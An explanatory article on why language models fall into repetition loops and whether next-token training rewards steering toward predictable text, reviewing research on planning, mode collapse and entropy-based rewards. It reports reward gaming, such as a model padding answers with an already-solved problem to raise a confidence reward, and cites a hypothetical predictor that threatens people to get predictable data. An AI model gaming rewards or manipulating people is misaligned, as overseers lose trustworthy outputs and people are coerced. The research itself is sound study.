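The puzzles provide better evidence. The researchers used likelihood training throughout, yet loops appeared and disappeared as they changed the length of the paths or the training walks. In the version with one hard choice, according to the proposition, likelihood training and greedy decoding are enough to produce the loop, and a preference for predictable text would have worked against the loop. Such a preference is therefore not needed to explain why reasoning models loop more when they are small or the problem is hard, although it could still contribute in real models.

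This account fits the Phi-4 loops less well because they begin after the model has solved the problem, when no hard step remains. Perhaps the models failed to produce the end token and the repetition then reinforced itself, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this.

### Gemini's self-criticism

In 2025, a loop in Google's Gemini drew wide attention because the words it repeated were "I am a disgrace". PC Gamer reported that Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix a Reddit user's coding bug. Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, and continued through "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

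Some users took outputs like this as signs of distress. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* included a June 2025 post whose author was becoming concerned about AI welfare. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour "an annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had made updates to reduce the problem while it worked on a permanent solution.

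The output came after repeated failures on a hard task. It resembles the loops that Duan and colleagues describe, in which a model repeats an idea in new words before it repeats the exact wording. A looping bug would explain the 86 copies, but not why Gemini began to criticise itself.

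## Whether next-token training rewards making later text easier to predict

Copying, errors in learning and the decoding rule can all produce loops in a model that has no preference for predictable text, but likelihood training might still create such a preference. The usual argument is that training selects for low surprisal, which a model can get by predicting text well or by making the text easy to predict. On this argument, a capable enough model should learn to favour tokens that lead to predictable text, even when other tokens are more likely. A commenter under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports sometimes hearing this view. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a 2019 essay, considers an extreme version, in which a system trained to fill in hidden parts of files manipulates or threatens people until they give it files containing only zeros.

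Proponents compare language models to recommender systems, which choose articles or videos for a user. Developers score a recommender on how well it predicts the next click. Although this goal seems as short-sighted as predicting the next token, a recommender can also raise its score by shifting users' tastes until their clicks become easy to predict, and simulated recommenders have done so. Proponents admit that evidence from real platforms is scant. They mention a YouTube study that found no progression towards radical videos, although the researchers didn't log in, which may have reduced personalisation. On this view, a strong language model could likewise lower its loss by steering its text towards passages that are easy to predict, or even by persuading people to train it with more data and computing power.

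### The training text is fixed

The reply is that no prediction can change the text during training, because the text already exists. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −log P(x₁; θ) − log P(x₂ | x₁; θ) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The weights affect only the probabilities. Every x comes from the training text, including the earlier tokens that the model reads as context.

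*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a later essay by the same writer, calls this postdiction. In training, GPT-3 guesses a hidden word that someone probably wrote years earlier, so the answer is fixed before the guess.

For steering to pay, the x's would have to depend on θ. The average loss over all possible texts is

Σ (frequency of the text) × (loss on the text)

When a model is trained on existing text, a small change to its weights alters the loss on each text but not how often each text appears. If the model generated the texts itself, the same change would also alter their frequencies, and generating predictable texts more often and surprising ones less often would lower the average loss. Likelihood training on existing text therefore doesn't reward the model for steering toward predictable text.

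Suppose that after a particular opening, human writers use token A half the time and token B half the time. After A, the next token is always the same. After B, it is equally likely to be any of eight tokens, so an accurate model has a loss of 3 bits on it. The model's average loss is 1 bit on the first token and 1.5 bits on the second, or 2.5 bits in total.

Now suppose the model gives A, which leads to more predictable text, a probability of 90%. Human writers still use A only half the time, so the average loss on the first token is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 3.32 = 1.74 bits. The average loss on the second is still 1.5 bits, so the total rises to 3.24. If we scored the model on its own samples instead, A would occur 90% of the time. The average loss would then be 0.47 bits on the first token and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 bits on the second, for a total of 0.77.

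| Probability given to A | Average surprisal on human text (bits) | Average surprisal on the model's own samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 2.63 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 4.83 | 0.11 |
| 100% | unlimited | 0 |

The idea that a loop earns a perfect score fits the last column, where a model is scored on text it has written. Base models are trained as in the middle column, where any tilt toward predictable text makes the score worse. Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, do score a model on its own text.

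### Why recommenders are different

The articles a recommender shows influence which users come back and what they click next, so its output affects its later input. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, whether or not the learning algorithm responds to it. By this definition, a recommender has an incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues treat the incentive as absent when a model learns from examples drawn independently from a fixed source.

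Even where this incentive exists, ordinary training may not teach a model to act on it. In the simplest test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, however, the other becomes easy to predict at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, it also removes 1 from the error at the next step, so a guess just above 0.5 lowers the total. Programs trained with plain gradient descent almost never made such guesses, because each update compares a guess only with its own target and pulls it back towards zero.

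The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had made its own later task easier now looked like a better learner, so the procedure copied it. Large populations often ended up making the bad guess because selection favoured it for its later effects.

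On a simulated news site, recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so their results show that a training method can exploit such influence, but they don't show how easily real readers' tastes shift.

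Ordinary language model training differs from the simulation in both respects. The model's predictions don't change the training text, and gradient descent doesn't select models based on whether their later examples were easier to predict. Developers may train several models and keep the one with the lowest loss, but if they measure that loss on unseen human text, the models can't make that text easier to predict either.

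The recommender comparison fits better when people act on a predictor's forecasts while it is still learning. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a hypothetical stock-forecasting model whose users buy when it predicts a rise and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Their purchases push prices up, so forecasts of a fall prove wrong more often, and the model gradually stops making them. This doesn't require a population of competing learners, because people's reactions change the training data.

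### Looking ahead without steering

People sometimes reject the reply because language models do take later text into account. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three senses of "myopic" that are often confused.

A model may use predictions about later text to predict the next token. To predict a chess move, for instance, it helps to consider how the opponent could respond. Training rewards this lookahead because it makes the current prediction more accurate.

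A model may also compute information at one position that helps it predict later tokens. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to make its results useful for later predictions. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next token is almost certainly "is". Because the network has limited capacity, this work can make its prediction of the next token worse.

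A model would be *steering the text* if it changed the next token's probability because of what would follow that token. Training on existing text doesn't reward this, so models "are not incentivized to predict tokens that make the future easier to predict". The essay calls such training consequence-blind, and uses the term only for this kind of myopia.

A commenter on the essay illustrates the differences with a toy model trained on triplets (x, z₁, z₂). One component, f, summarises x. A second, g₁, predicts z₁ from the summary, and a third, g₂, predicts z₂ from the summary and the true value of z₁.

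Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. Predicting z₁ = 0 more often would not help g₂ predict z₂, because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicted. Training therefore doesn't push g₁ towards the easy case.

Next-token training also doesn't teach g₁ to add information to its output to help g₂. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, so that x = 10 gives 55 and 89. If g₂ were too small to compute 89 by itself, g₁ could help by outputting 55.0000000000034. The final digits give the previous Fibonacci number, 34, which g₂ would only have to add to 55. But g₂ never receives those digits in training, and they make g₁'s answer slightly wrong.

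The shared component f is different because it affects both predictions. If its summary has room for only one detail, training may keep the one that helps predict z₂ and drop the one that helps predict z₁, making the second prediction more accurate and the first less so. Even then, g₁ does best by giving the true frequencies in the cases it can no longer tell apart, so this trade-off isn't steering. If the dropped detail would have revealed whether A or B came next, g₁ would give each 50%, without favouring A.

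### How much models prepare

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure this preparation for later tokens, which they call pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps predict the current token often also helps with later ones.

The weights used at one position affect the loss at that position and at every later one. To prevent pre-caching, the researchers blocked the training signal from later losses, so that the computation at each position was trained only to predict the next token. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the answer sometimes depends on the sines of ten earlier inputs. A normally trained model learned to compute each sine as soon as the input arrived, before it was needed. This still worked when half or more of the answers didn't depend on the sines. In one such setting,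 the normal model's error was 0.003 and the blocked model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. The table shows the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, measured as average surprisal with natural logarithms.

| Training method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Signal from later losses blocked | 3.40 |
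| Earlier computations supplied by the normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier computations | 5.33 |

Most of GPT-2's gain from earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs. The third row suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly reduces accuracy on the next one. That model could use all its computation to predict the next token, because the normal model had handled the earlier positions, but its loss was only 0.02 lower. In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. Informal experiments in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* showed the same trend.

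The copying circuits that sustain loops depend on this kind of preparation. A previous-token head's record may do little for the next prediction, but an induction head uses it later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) gave small transformers a task that required a similar two-step circuit. The models couldn't learn the task when the training signal from later losses was blocked. Training can therefore build these circuits without rewarding loops, because they help the model predict ordinary text accurately.

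Rofin and colleagues also describe how a model can compute apparently useless information without preparing for later text. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others too. Finding information about later text inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing for that text, and weaker evidence that it is steering the text.

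### How far ahead models plan

The reply is compatible with models being able to plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and shaped the words leading up to it.

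Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. This test is stricter than checking whether future words can be read from the model's internal state, which a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass without planning.

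One test prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model must anticipate the noun to choose the right article. Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always chose "a". In models that succeeded, switching off features for the planned word made "an" less probable. Strengthening those features greatly helped the models with at least 4 billion parameters on examples they had failed.

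This kind of planning makes the current prediction more accurate. Suppose 60% of writers continue with "an accountant" and the rest with "a bookkeeper", "a clerk" or some other noun that takes "a". A model that anticipates these nouns can give "an" a probability of 0.6. A model that steers towards predictable text might anticipate the same nouns but give "an" 0.8, because the noun after "an" is nearly certain, while several could follow "a". Likelihood training would reward anticipating the nouns but penalise the extra 0.2.

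Longer plans are less common. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 rhyming couplets. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about how much evidence is needed to call something a plan.

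How far models look ahead also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that learned text generated from a grammar mainly anticipated the next few tokens, while models that learned to find paths through a graph encoded information about more distant ones. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues tried to read the final answer from the internal states of models writing a chain of thought. On multi-step problems, they could do this reliably only near the end, after the model had done the relevant steps, though earlier states sometimes contained a rough guess.

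Models may plan only a short way ahead partly because their training text is fixed. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that fails to predict "an" still has "an" in its context at the next position, because the human author wrote it. During training, the model never has to finish a sentence that it started badly. They suggest that training on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan. But the models in these studies can already look a few words ahead, and larger ones will probably look further. Such models might also be able to estimate how predictable their later text will be, so the argument that models don't steer toward predictable text has to rest on what training rewards.

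### No reward for avoiding loops

Likelihood training gives a model no direct incentive to avoid loops and no incentive to seek them, because the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows during training. A human author supplies each next token, and the text continues with something new. When GPT-2 writes a sentence twice and then predicts a third copy, that context exists only because a decoder fed the model's output back to it.

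Human text contains too few repeated sentences for training to put much pressure on a model to predict them well. Xu, Liu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02% in Wikipedia. At that rate, predictions that were worse by a full bit per token in those sentences would raise the model's average loss by only about 0.0002 bits. DITTO trained models on artificial examples of repetition, so such errors had a larger effect on the loss.

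So the fact that loops survive training is poor evidence that training favoured them. As a model gets better at prediction in general, it may still loop less often because it makes fewer of the mistakes that start loops.

### Could a model prefer predictable text anyway?

Training incentives influence what a model learns but don't strictly determine it. A model could learn to give each text its correct probability, or to keep surprisal low by any available means. On fixed text, the only way to keep surprisal low is to predict accurately, so both models would make the same predictions. They would differ only once their own tokens entered the context. AI safety researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a model to adopt the intended goal.

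A strong preference for predictable text is unlikely to survive training if it also operates on human text. In the example with tokens A and B, giving one token a probability of 90% instead of 50% adds an average of 0.74 bits to the loss each time the choice comes up. A probability of 55% adds only 0.007 bits, and 51% adds 0.0003. Training might leave a bias that small in place, particularly in rare contexts, but something else would have to explain why the bias favored predictable text.

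A faulty way of looking ahead could make a model steer towards text that is easier to predict. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* argued that gradient descent wouldn't produce steering, because it only adjusts a model to have done better on past examples. Its author became less confident of this within weeks. *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* describes a system that searches for plausible wider contexts to help it predict the next word. Suppose it finds that word X would probably lead to Y, which it had rated unlikely. It should normally raise the probability it gives Y. If it lowers the probability of X instead, it avoids X because of what would follow, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

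The earlier beam search example shows how this could favour predictable text. The most probable text beginning with A had a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.36 for B. A network that judged each token in this way would give B a probability of 86% instead of the correct 40%. Its output would look as if the network aimed to reduce surprisal, even though it had no such goal.

Commenters on the essay reply that gradient descent penalises any reasoning that makes the next prediction worse, however abstract. The network in this example would average 1.77 bits of surprisal on the first token of human text, while an accurate model would average 0.97. Training would probably correct an error this large in common contexts. The essay's concern remains reasonable for unusual contexts, where a model must rely on rules it learned elsewhere.

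A goal that became active only when the model was continuing its own output would not increase the loss during training on human text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that larger models often detect that they are generating text, because their output drifts away from anything in the training data. One commenter reported seeing the same thing, but others doubted it and asked for a reproducible demonstration with base models.

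Whether such a goal would arise without a reward depends partly on whether it makes the model simpler. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, one participant argues that training can find a model with hidden aims just because it is the simplest one that performs well. The essay's author answers that a robot needs to plan its actions in the world but a text predictor doesn't, so a predictor without that ability should be simpler and score just as well. The participant objects that planning may require little beyond abilities a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through possibilities. The author leans against this but isn't certain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is also fairly hopeful, and calls prediction the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of because the objective is so simple.

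The author's answer seems stronger for the narrow goal of making later text easier to predict. To steer toward such text, a model would need to estimate how surprising the text after each candidate token would be and let that estimate change the token's probability. Good predictors may well develop the estimate. But letting it change the probability doesn't improve accuracy on human text, so the model would need some way to keep the estimate and the probability separate during training and connect them afterwards, which is possible but makes the model more complicated.

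The earlier results on pure sampling are also evidence against a strong goal of this kind. The model wrote everything after the prompt in those samples, so a strong preference for predictable text that was active in its own writing should have made the samples easier to predict than human text, but they were harder.

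## What changes when a model is trained on its own output

Likelihood training scores a model on text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text and a program scores it. Training then tries to raise the average score,

J(θ) = Σ P(text; θ) × R(text)

where the sum covers every text the model could write and R is the reward for a text. Because P depends on the weights θ, the model can improve its score by writing well-rewarded texts more often.

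A common procedure samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then raises the probability of tokens in above-average responses and lowers it for tokens in the others. Whether an early token becomes more probable therefore depends on everything that follows it.

Suppose a model starts half of its solutions to a geometry problem with algebra and half with a diagram. Starting with algebra leads to the right answer 80% of the time, and starting with a diagram 40% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the algebra solutions score on average 0.2 above the overall mean of 0.6, and the diagram solutions 0.2 below it. Training shifts probability toward algebra, and if it continues long enough, the entropy of the choice between the two openings falls from 1 bit to almost zero. The output becomes more predictable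 even though the reward depends only on correct answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model with lower entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. Many developers limit this narrowing by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Narrower output after fine-tuning

In 2022, people who used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions, noticed that its answers varied little. Asked "are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often with token probabilities above 99%. The older base model, davinci, gave varied answers. Asked for a random number up to 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci only slightly favoured 42. This narrowing became known as mode collapse.

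People at first attributed mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 with a related method that used the same feedback data. Models trained with RLHF also show mode collapse, so more than one kind of training can cause it.

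Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs, computed with natural logarithms, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always had four equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always wrote the same text would have a branching factor of 1. The branching factor is roughly the model's perplexity on its own samples.

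With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, fine-tuned Llama models had branching factors 2 to 5 times lower than their base models. At the start of a response, the difference could be tenfold, such as 1.2 instead of 12. This leaves few likely tokens to sample from, whatever the decoding rule. On science and mathematics questions, switching from cautious sampling settings to pure sampling lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3 base model with 70 billion parameters from 78.0% to 63.5%. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

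Much of the narrowing came from likelihood training. In one series of models, fine-tuning on example responses reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on human preferences lowered it to 2.17, using PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. In another model family, fine-tuning on example responses had a larger effect than DPO at 7 billion parameters but a smaller one at 13 billion. Example responses are fixed text, so training on them doesn't reward steering. They may simply be more uniform than the internet text that base models learn from.

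Yang and colleagues also tested whether a base model already contains these narrow paths. A base model wrote most of each response, but when it was unsure of the next token, a smaller fine-tuned model supplied a word. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterward. A few typical opening words, such as "Sure", may be enough to make a base model continue in a predictable style.

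The branching factor usually fell as a response went on, even in base models given random characters as a prompt. Replacing the beginning of an output with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it then fell again. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the entropy of base models' samples rose with length. The sampling rule may explain the difference, because a cutoff at p = 0.9 removes many of the improbable tokens that send a text off course.

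### Better at predicting their own text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained with RLHF predict other people's text worse than their base models do. They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text, including chat conversations like those used in fine-tuning. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

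But the RLHF models were far more confident on their own output, giving the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On human text, they spread small probabilities over slightly more tokens than the base models did. RLHF therefore doesn't act like a lower temperature, which would make a model more confident on every text.

The researchers then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, choosing settings that gave both kinds of model similar overall variety. On average, 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt shared a run of ten tokens, and a quarter shared a run of 25. Nearly all the responses to a question about Python and JavaScript contained the same long phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans.

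Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans work like an outline. To write a long, coherent response, a model has to predict what it will write later. A base model samples from many possible documents, and one odd token can lead to a continuation it didn't prepare for. A familiar phrase with a reliable continuation reduces that risk. They argue that any model that acts toward distant goals will need to make its own future predictable, which will make it somewhat worse at predicting other text.

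If they are right, ordinary RLHF could teach a model to steer toward predictable text as a means to a good response. But the model may reuse these phrases just because they earn high scores. The study also found that a simple classifier could predict upcoming tokens more accurately from an RLHF model's internal state than from a base model's. This is weak evidence of planning, since predictable text is easier to anticipate whether or not the model plans.

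### When predictability is the reward

The biased coin from earlier shows what happens when a model is scored on the probability of its own text. Suppose a fixed scorer gives heads a probability of 0.6 and rewards each toss with the logarithm of its probability. A model that produces 60% heads averages −0.97 bits per toss, while one that always produces heads averages −0.74. Unlike likelihood training, this reward therefore favours the model that always produces heads.

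Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. In any context, the average reward is the average of the possible tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by how likely the model is to pick each token. Training can change these weights, so the average reward is highest when the model always picks the token with the highest log-probability.

If the model scores itself, it can do even better by learning to give whatever it writes a probability close to 1. A loop such as "a a a a" is one of the best outputs under this reward, because each new "a" is almost perfectly predictable, but any other fixed text would score just as well. Which text a model learns depends on where it starts and on the details of the reward. It need not end up writing "a" forever, although people on online forums often argue that it should.

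Since 2025, several groups have rewarded models for confidence on purpose, hoping that confident answers are more often correct. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the reward

R = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

where H₁ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the first position, and so on for all T tokens of the response. Training used no correct answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME. A reward that only checked the format of the answer brought it to 15.6%, so better formatting explains only part of the gain.

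In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded self-certainty, a measure of how far a model's next-token distributions are from giving every token the same probability. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics test, close to the 63.6% it reached when rewarded for correct answers instead. With the self-certainty reward, its score on programming problems, which were not part of the training, also rose from 9.3% to 15.3%.

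The same study shows how much the choice of reward matters. A smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters often answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Rewarding self-certainty sharply reduced the nonsense and raised the model's score on the programming problems from 0% to 9.9%. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead, the model soon repeated the same character whatever the prompt, much as the "a a a a" argument predicts. They had expected this, because a model that already loops gets a high reward for looping, so training makes it loop more.

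### Early gains, then collapse

The gains often don't last. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that most base models improved for about the first 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes ending up worse than they started. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format. The models also used words like "but" and "wait" less often, which tend to mark uncertain points. A reward for low entropy discourages such words even when the model needs to reconsider.

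Zhang and colleagues saw little benefit for instruction-tuned models, but every model that Prabhudesai and colleagues improved was instruction-tuned. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, while Prabhudesai and colleagues got their AIME result by training on the 30 test questions themselves, without the answers.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen base model with five rewards of this kind.

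| Reward | What a response earns | Result of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of its next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | The average log-probability of its tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability | The product of its tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Self-certainty | The average distance of its next-token distributions from an even spread | Gradual decline |
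| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |

Adjusting the training settings changed when performance fell but almost never prevented it. With the most stable settings, collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

A reward based on a text's probability can favour short answers or repetition, depending on whether it uses the total or the average per token. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.9 in a five-token answer and 0.99 in a 200-token loop. The answer has a total surprisal of 0.76 bits and the loop 2.9, so a reward based on the whole text's probability favours the answer. The answer averages 0.15 bits per token and the loop 0.014, so a reward based on the average favours the loop. Exact search returned empty texts for the same reason that rewarding the whole text's probability shortens answers.

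Training also produced predictable text that was neither short nor a loop. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the reward was self-certainty, measured by a fixed copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the trained model began adding an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. It didn't happen when the scorer was updated along with the model.

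Rewarding confidence helps at first because it makes the model favor its likeliest answers more strongly. He et al. show this for majority voting. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the current model, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three updates. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. This improves accuracy if the most common answer is right and locks in a mistake if it is wrong. When the researchers trained on single problems with the log-probability reward, the model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases.

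Majority voting can also make a model give the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also worked through a problem about a spinning wheel correctly and then answered 0. Each response earned the full reward because all the samples gave the same answer.

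*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this collapse happens mainly when there are many training problems. Voting pushes the model toward the answer it already favours on each problem. But the problems share parameters, so a slight general bias toward one answer receives a training signal from all of them at once. With N problems, each one gets 1/N of the training, so adding problems makes the model take longer to settle on an answer to each and gives the shared bias more time to grow. In a small transformer, removing the shared bias prevented the collapse, and restoring the bias made the collapse happen again.

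The damage was milder in writing tasks. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding log-probability made output more formulaic, but most scores from an AI judge rose slightly. Their training added a reference response from the dataset to each group of samples, which may have limited the drift. They got better results by adding a bonus for tokens that were characteristic of good writing but not already highly probable.

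### Low entropy without loops

Low entropy doesn't have to lead to repetition. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2,000 short passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the models predicted those passages almost perfectly. This is likelihood training on fixed text, taken much further than usual. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, with text generated by greedy decoding.

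| Measure | Original | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy on human text | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| Average probability of the top token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Perplexity on human text | 13.1 | 103 |
| Distinct tokens in the last 96 tokens of output | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Output rated at least as good as the human original | 25.6% | 42.9% |

In the original human texts, 73.8% of the tokens were distinct. The hyperfitted model came much closer to this than the original model did, even though its predictions had far lower entropy. It also did better than the original model did with nucleus sampling, which produced 57.0% distinct tokens and scored 38.5% in the ratings.

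The model was not just copying its training passages. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with those passages, and blocking such copying hardly changed the results. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the model's top predictions, so the passages alone don't determine which tokens it gives high probability.

Carlsson and colleagues suggest that models can learn to rank good tokens first as a general skill. The training objective probably matters too. A low-entropy objective rewards any predictable text, including a loop, while hyperfitting rewards only certainty about the next word of a story, and stories rarely repeat the previous sentence.

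The entropy figures come from human text, so they don't show how confident the model was about its own output. Still, its top predictions led to new sentences under greedy decoding, so a sharp distribution alone doesn't explain a loop.

### A goal or a narrower distribution?

Training can lower the entropy of a model's output by making the model more certain in contexts that already occur, or by making it choose tokens that lead to contexts where it is more certain. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) separates these two effects mathematically. Methods that lower entropy on a fixed piece of text use only the first. Reinforcement learning with entropy as the reward uses the second, because it scores each sampled text by its entropy and makes lower-entropy texts more common.

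This is the best evidence that such a reward creates a preference for predictable text. The added solved problem, for example, only served to raise the score. Under other rewards, models learned to write very short answers or to repeat themselves, so training produced whichever kind of predictable text scored highest.

The opposing view is that training selected habits, which can persist without the model estimating their effects. A model that writes the same character for every prompt doesn't need to predict how certain it will be later. The analysis by He and colleagues supports this view, because it describes training as strengthening the answers a model already favours. Each model in these experiments also learned its own trick under its own reward, and none had to find a new way to be predictable after the old one stopped working.

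Observers had a similar disagreement about text-davinci-002. When someone changed words in the middle of its answer about bugs, it often adapted for a sentence and then returned to the same ending. This can look like the pursuit of a goal, but it would also happen if many different contexts made the same ending highly probable, even if the model didn't represent that ending as a goal.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to choose a token *because* it makes later text predictable. In the entropy-reward experiments, it is fair to say that training made a token more probable for that reason. But the model may not estimate later entropy when it writes, and none of these studies looked inside a model for such an estimate. For ordinary chat models, even the claim about training is doubtful, because they are rewarded for helpful or correct responses, and much of the narrowing in their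 output comes from imitating examples.

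## How to test for a preference for predictable text

A model trained with rewards for low entropy would probably favour predictable text. For other models, researchers would have to test for such a preference. The table shows what each explanation of loops predicts for four experiments.

| Experiment | Decoder effect | Learned bias toward copying | Steering toward predictable text |
|---|---|---|---|
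| Change the decoding rule | Loops mostly disappear under pure sampling | Loops may become rarer, but the model's probabilities for a given text stay the same | Same as for copying |
| Give the model repetitive text that it did not write | No unusual rise in the probability of another copy | Each copy makes the next one more probable | Copies become more probable, and other predictable continuations may too |
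| Switch off the copying circuits | Little change | Loops weaken or stop | The model turns to predictable text that needs no copying, such as counting |
| Offer a token that is less accurate now but makes later text easier to predict | The token gets its true frequency | The token gets its true frequency, if there is nothing to copy | The token gets more than its true frequency |

Only the last experiment directly tests whether a model steers toward predictable text. In the others, repetition and predictability rise together, so copying and steering can give the same result. Switching off repetition neurons stops some loops, but a model that steers should then produce some other predictable text, and detecting that would take a separate measurement. GPT-2 could still have a weak preference for predictable text despite the high perplexity of its pure samples. Hyperfitted models have low entropy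 but rarely loop.

A direct test has to offer the model a trade between accuracy now and predictability later, and measure whether its probabilities shift.

### Rare tokens with predictable sequels

In their 2022 forum post *Steering Behaviour*, Murphy and Megan propose testing for this preference by looking for tokens that are rare in the training text but lead to very predictable text. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text. An ordinary English word follows it 9,999 times, and the string "~!@" follows it once, and then the letter "a" repeats over and over. An accurate model should give "~!@" a probability of 0.01% after "this". A model that writes "~!@" more often than that seems to be steering toward the predictable run of a's.

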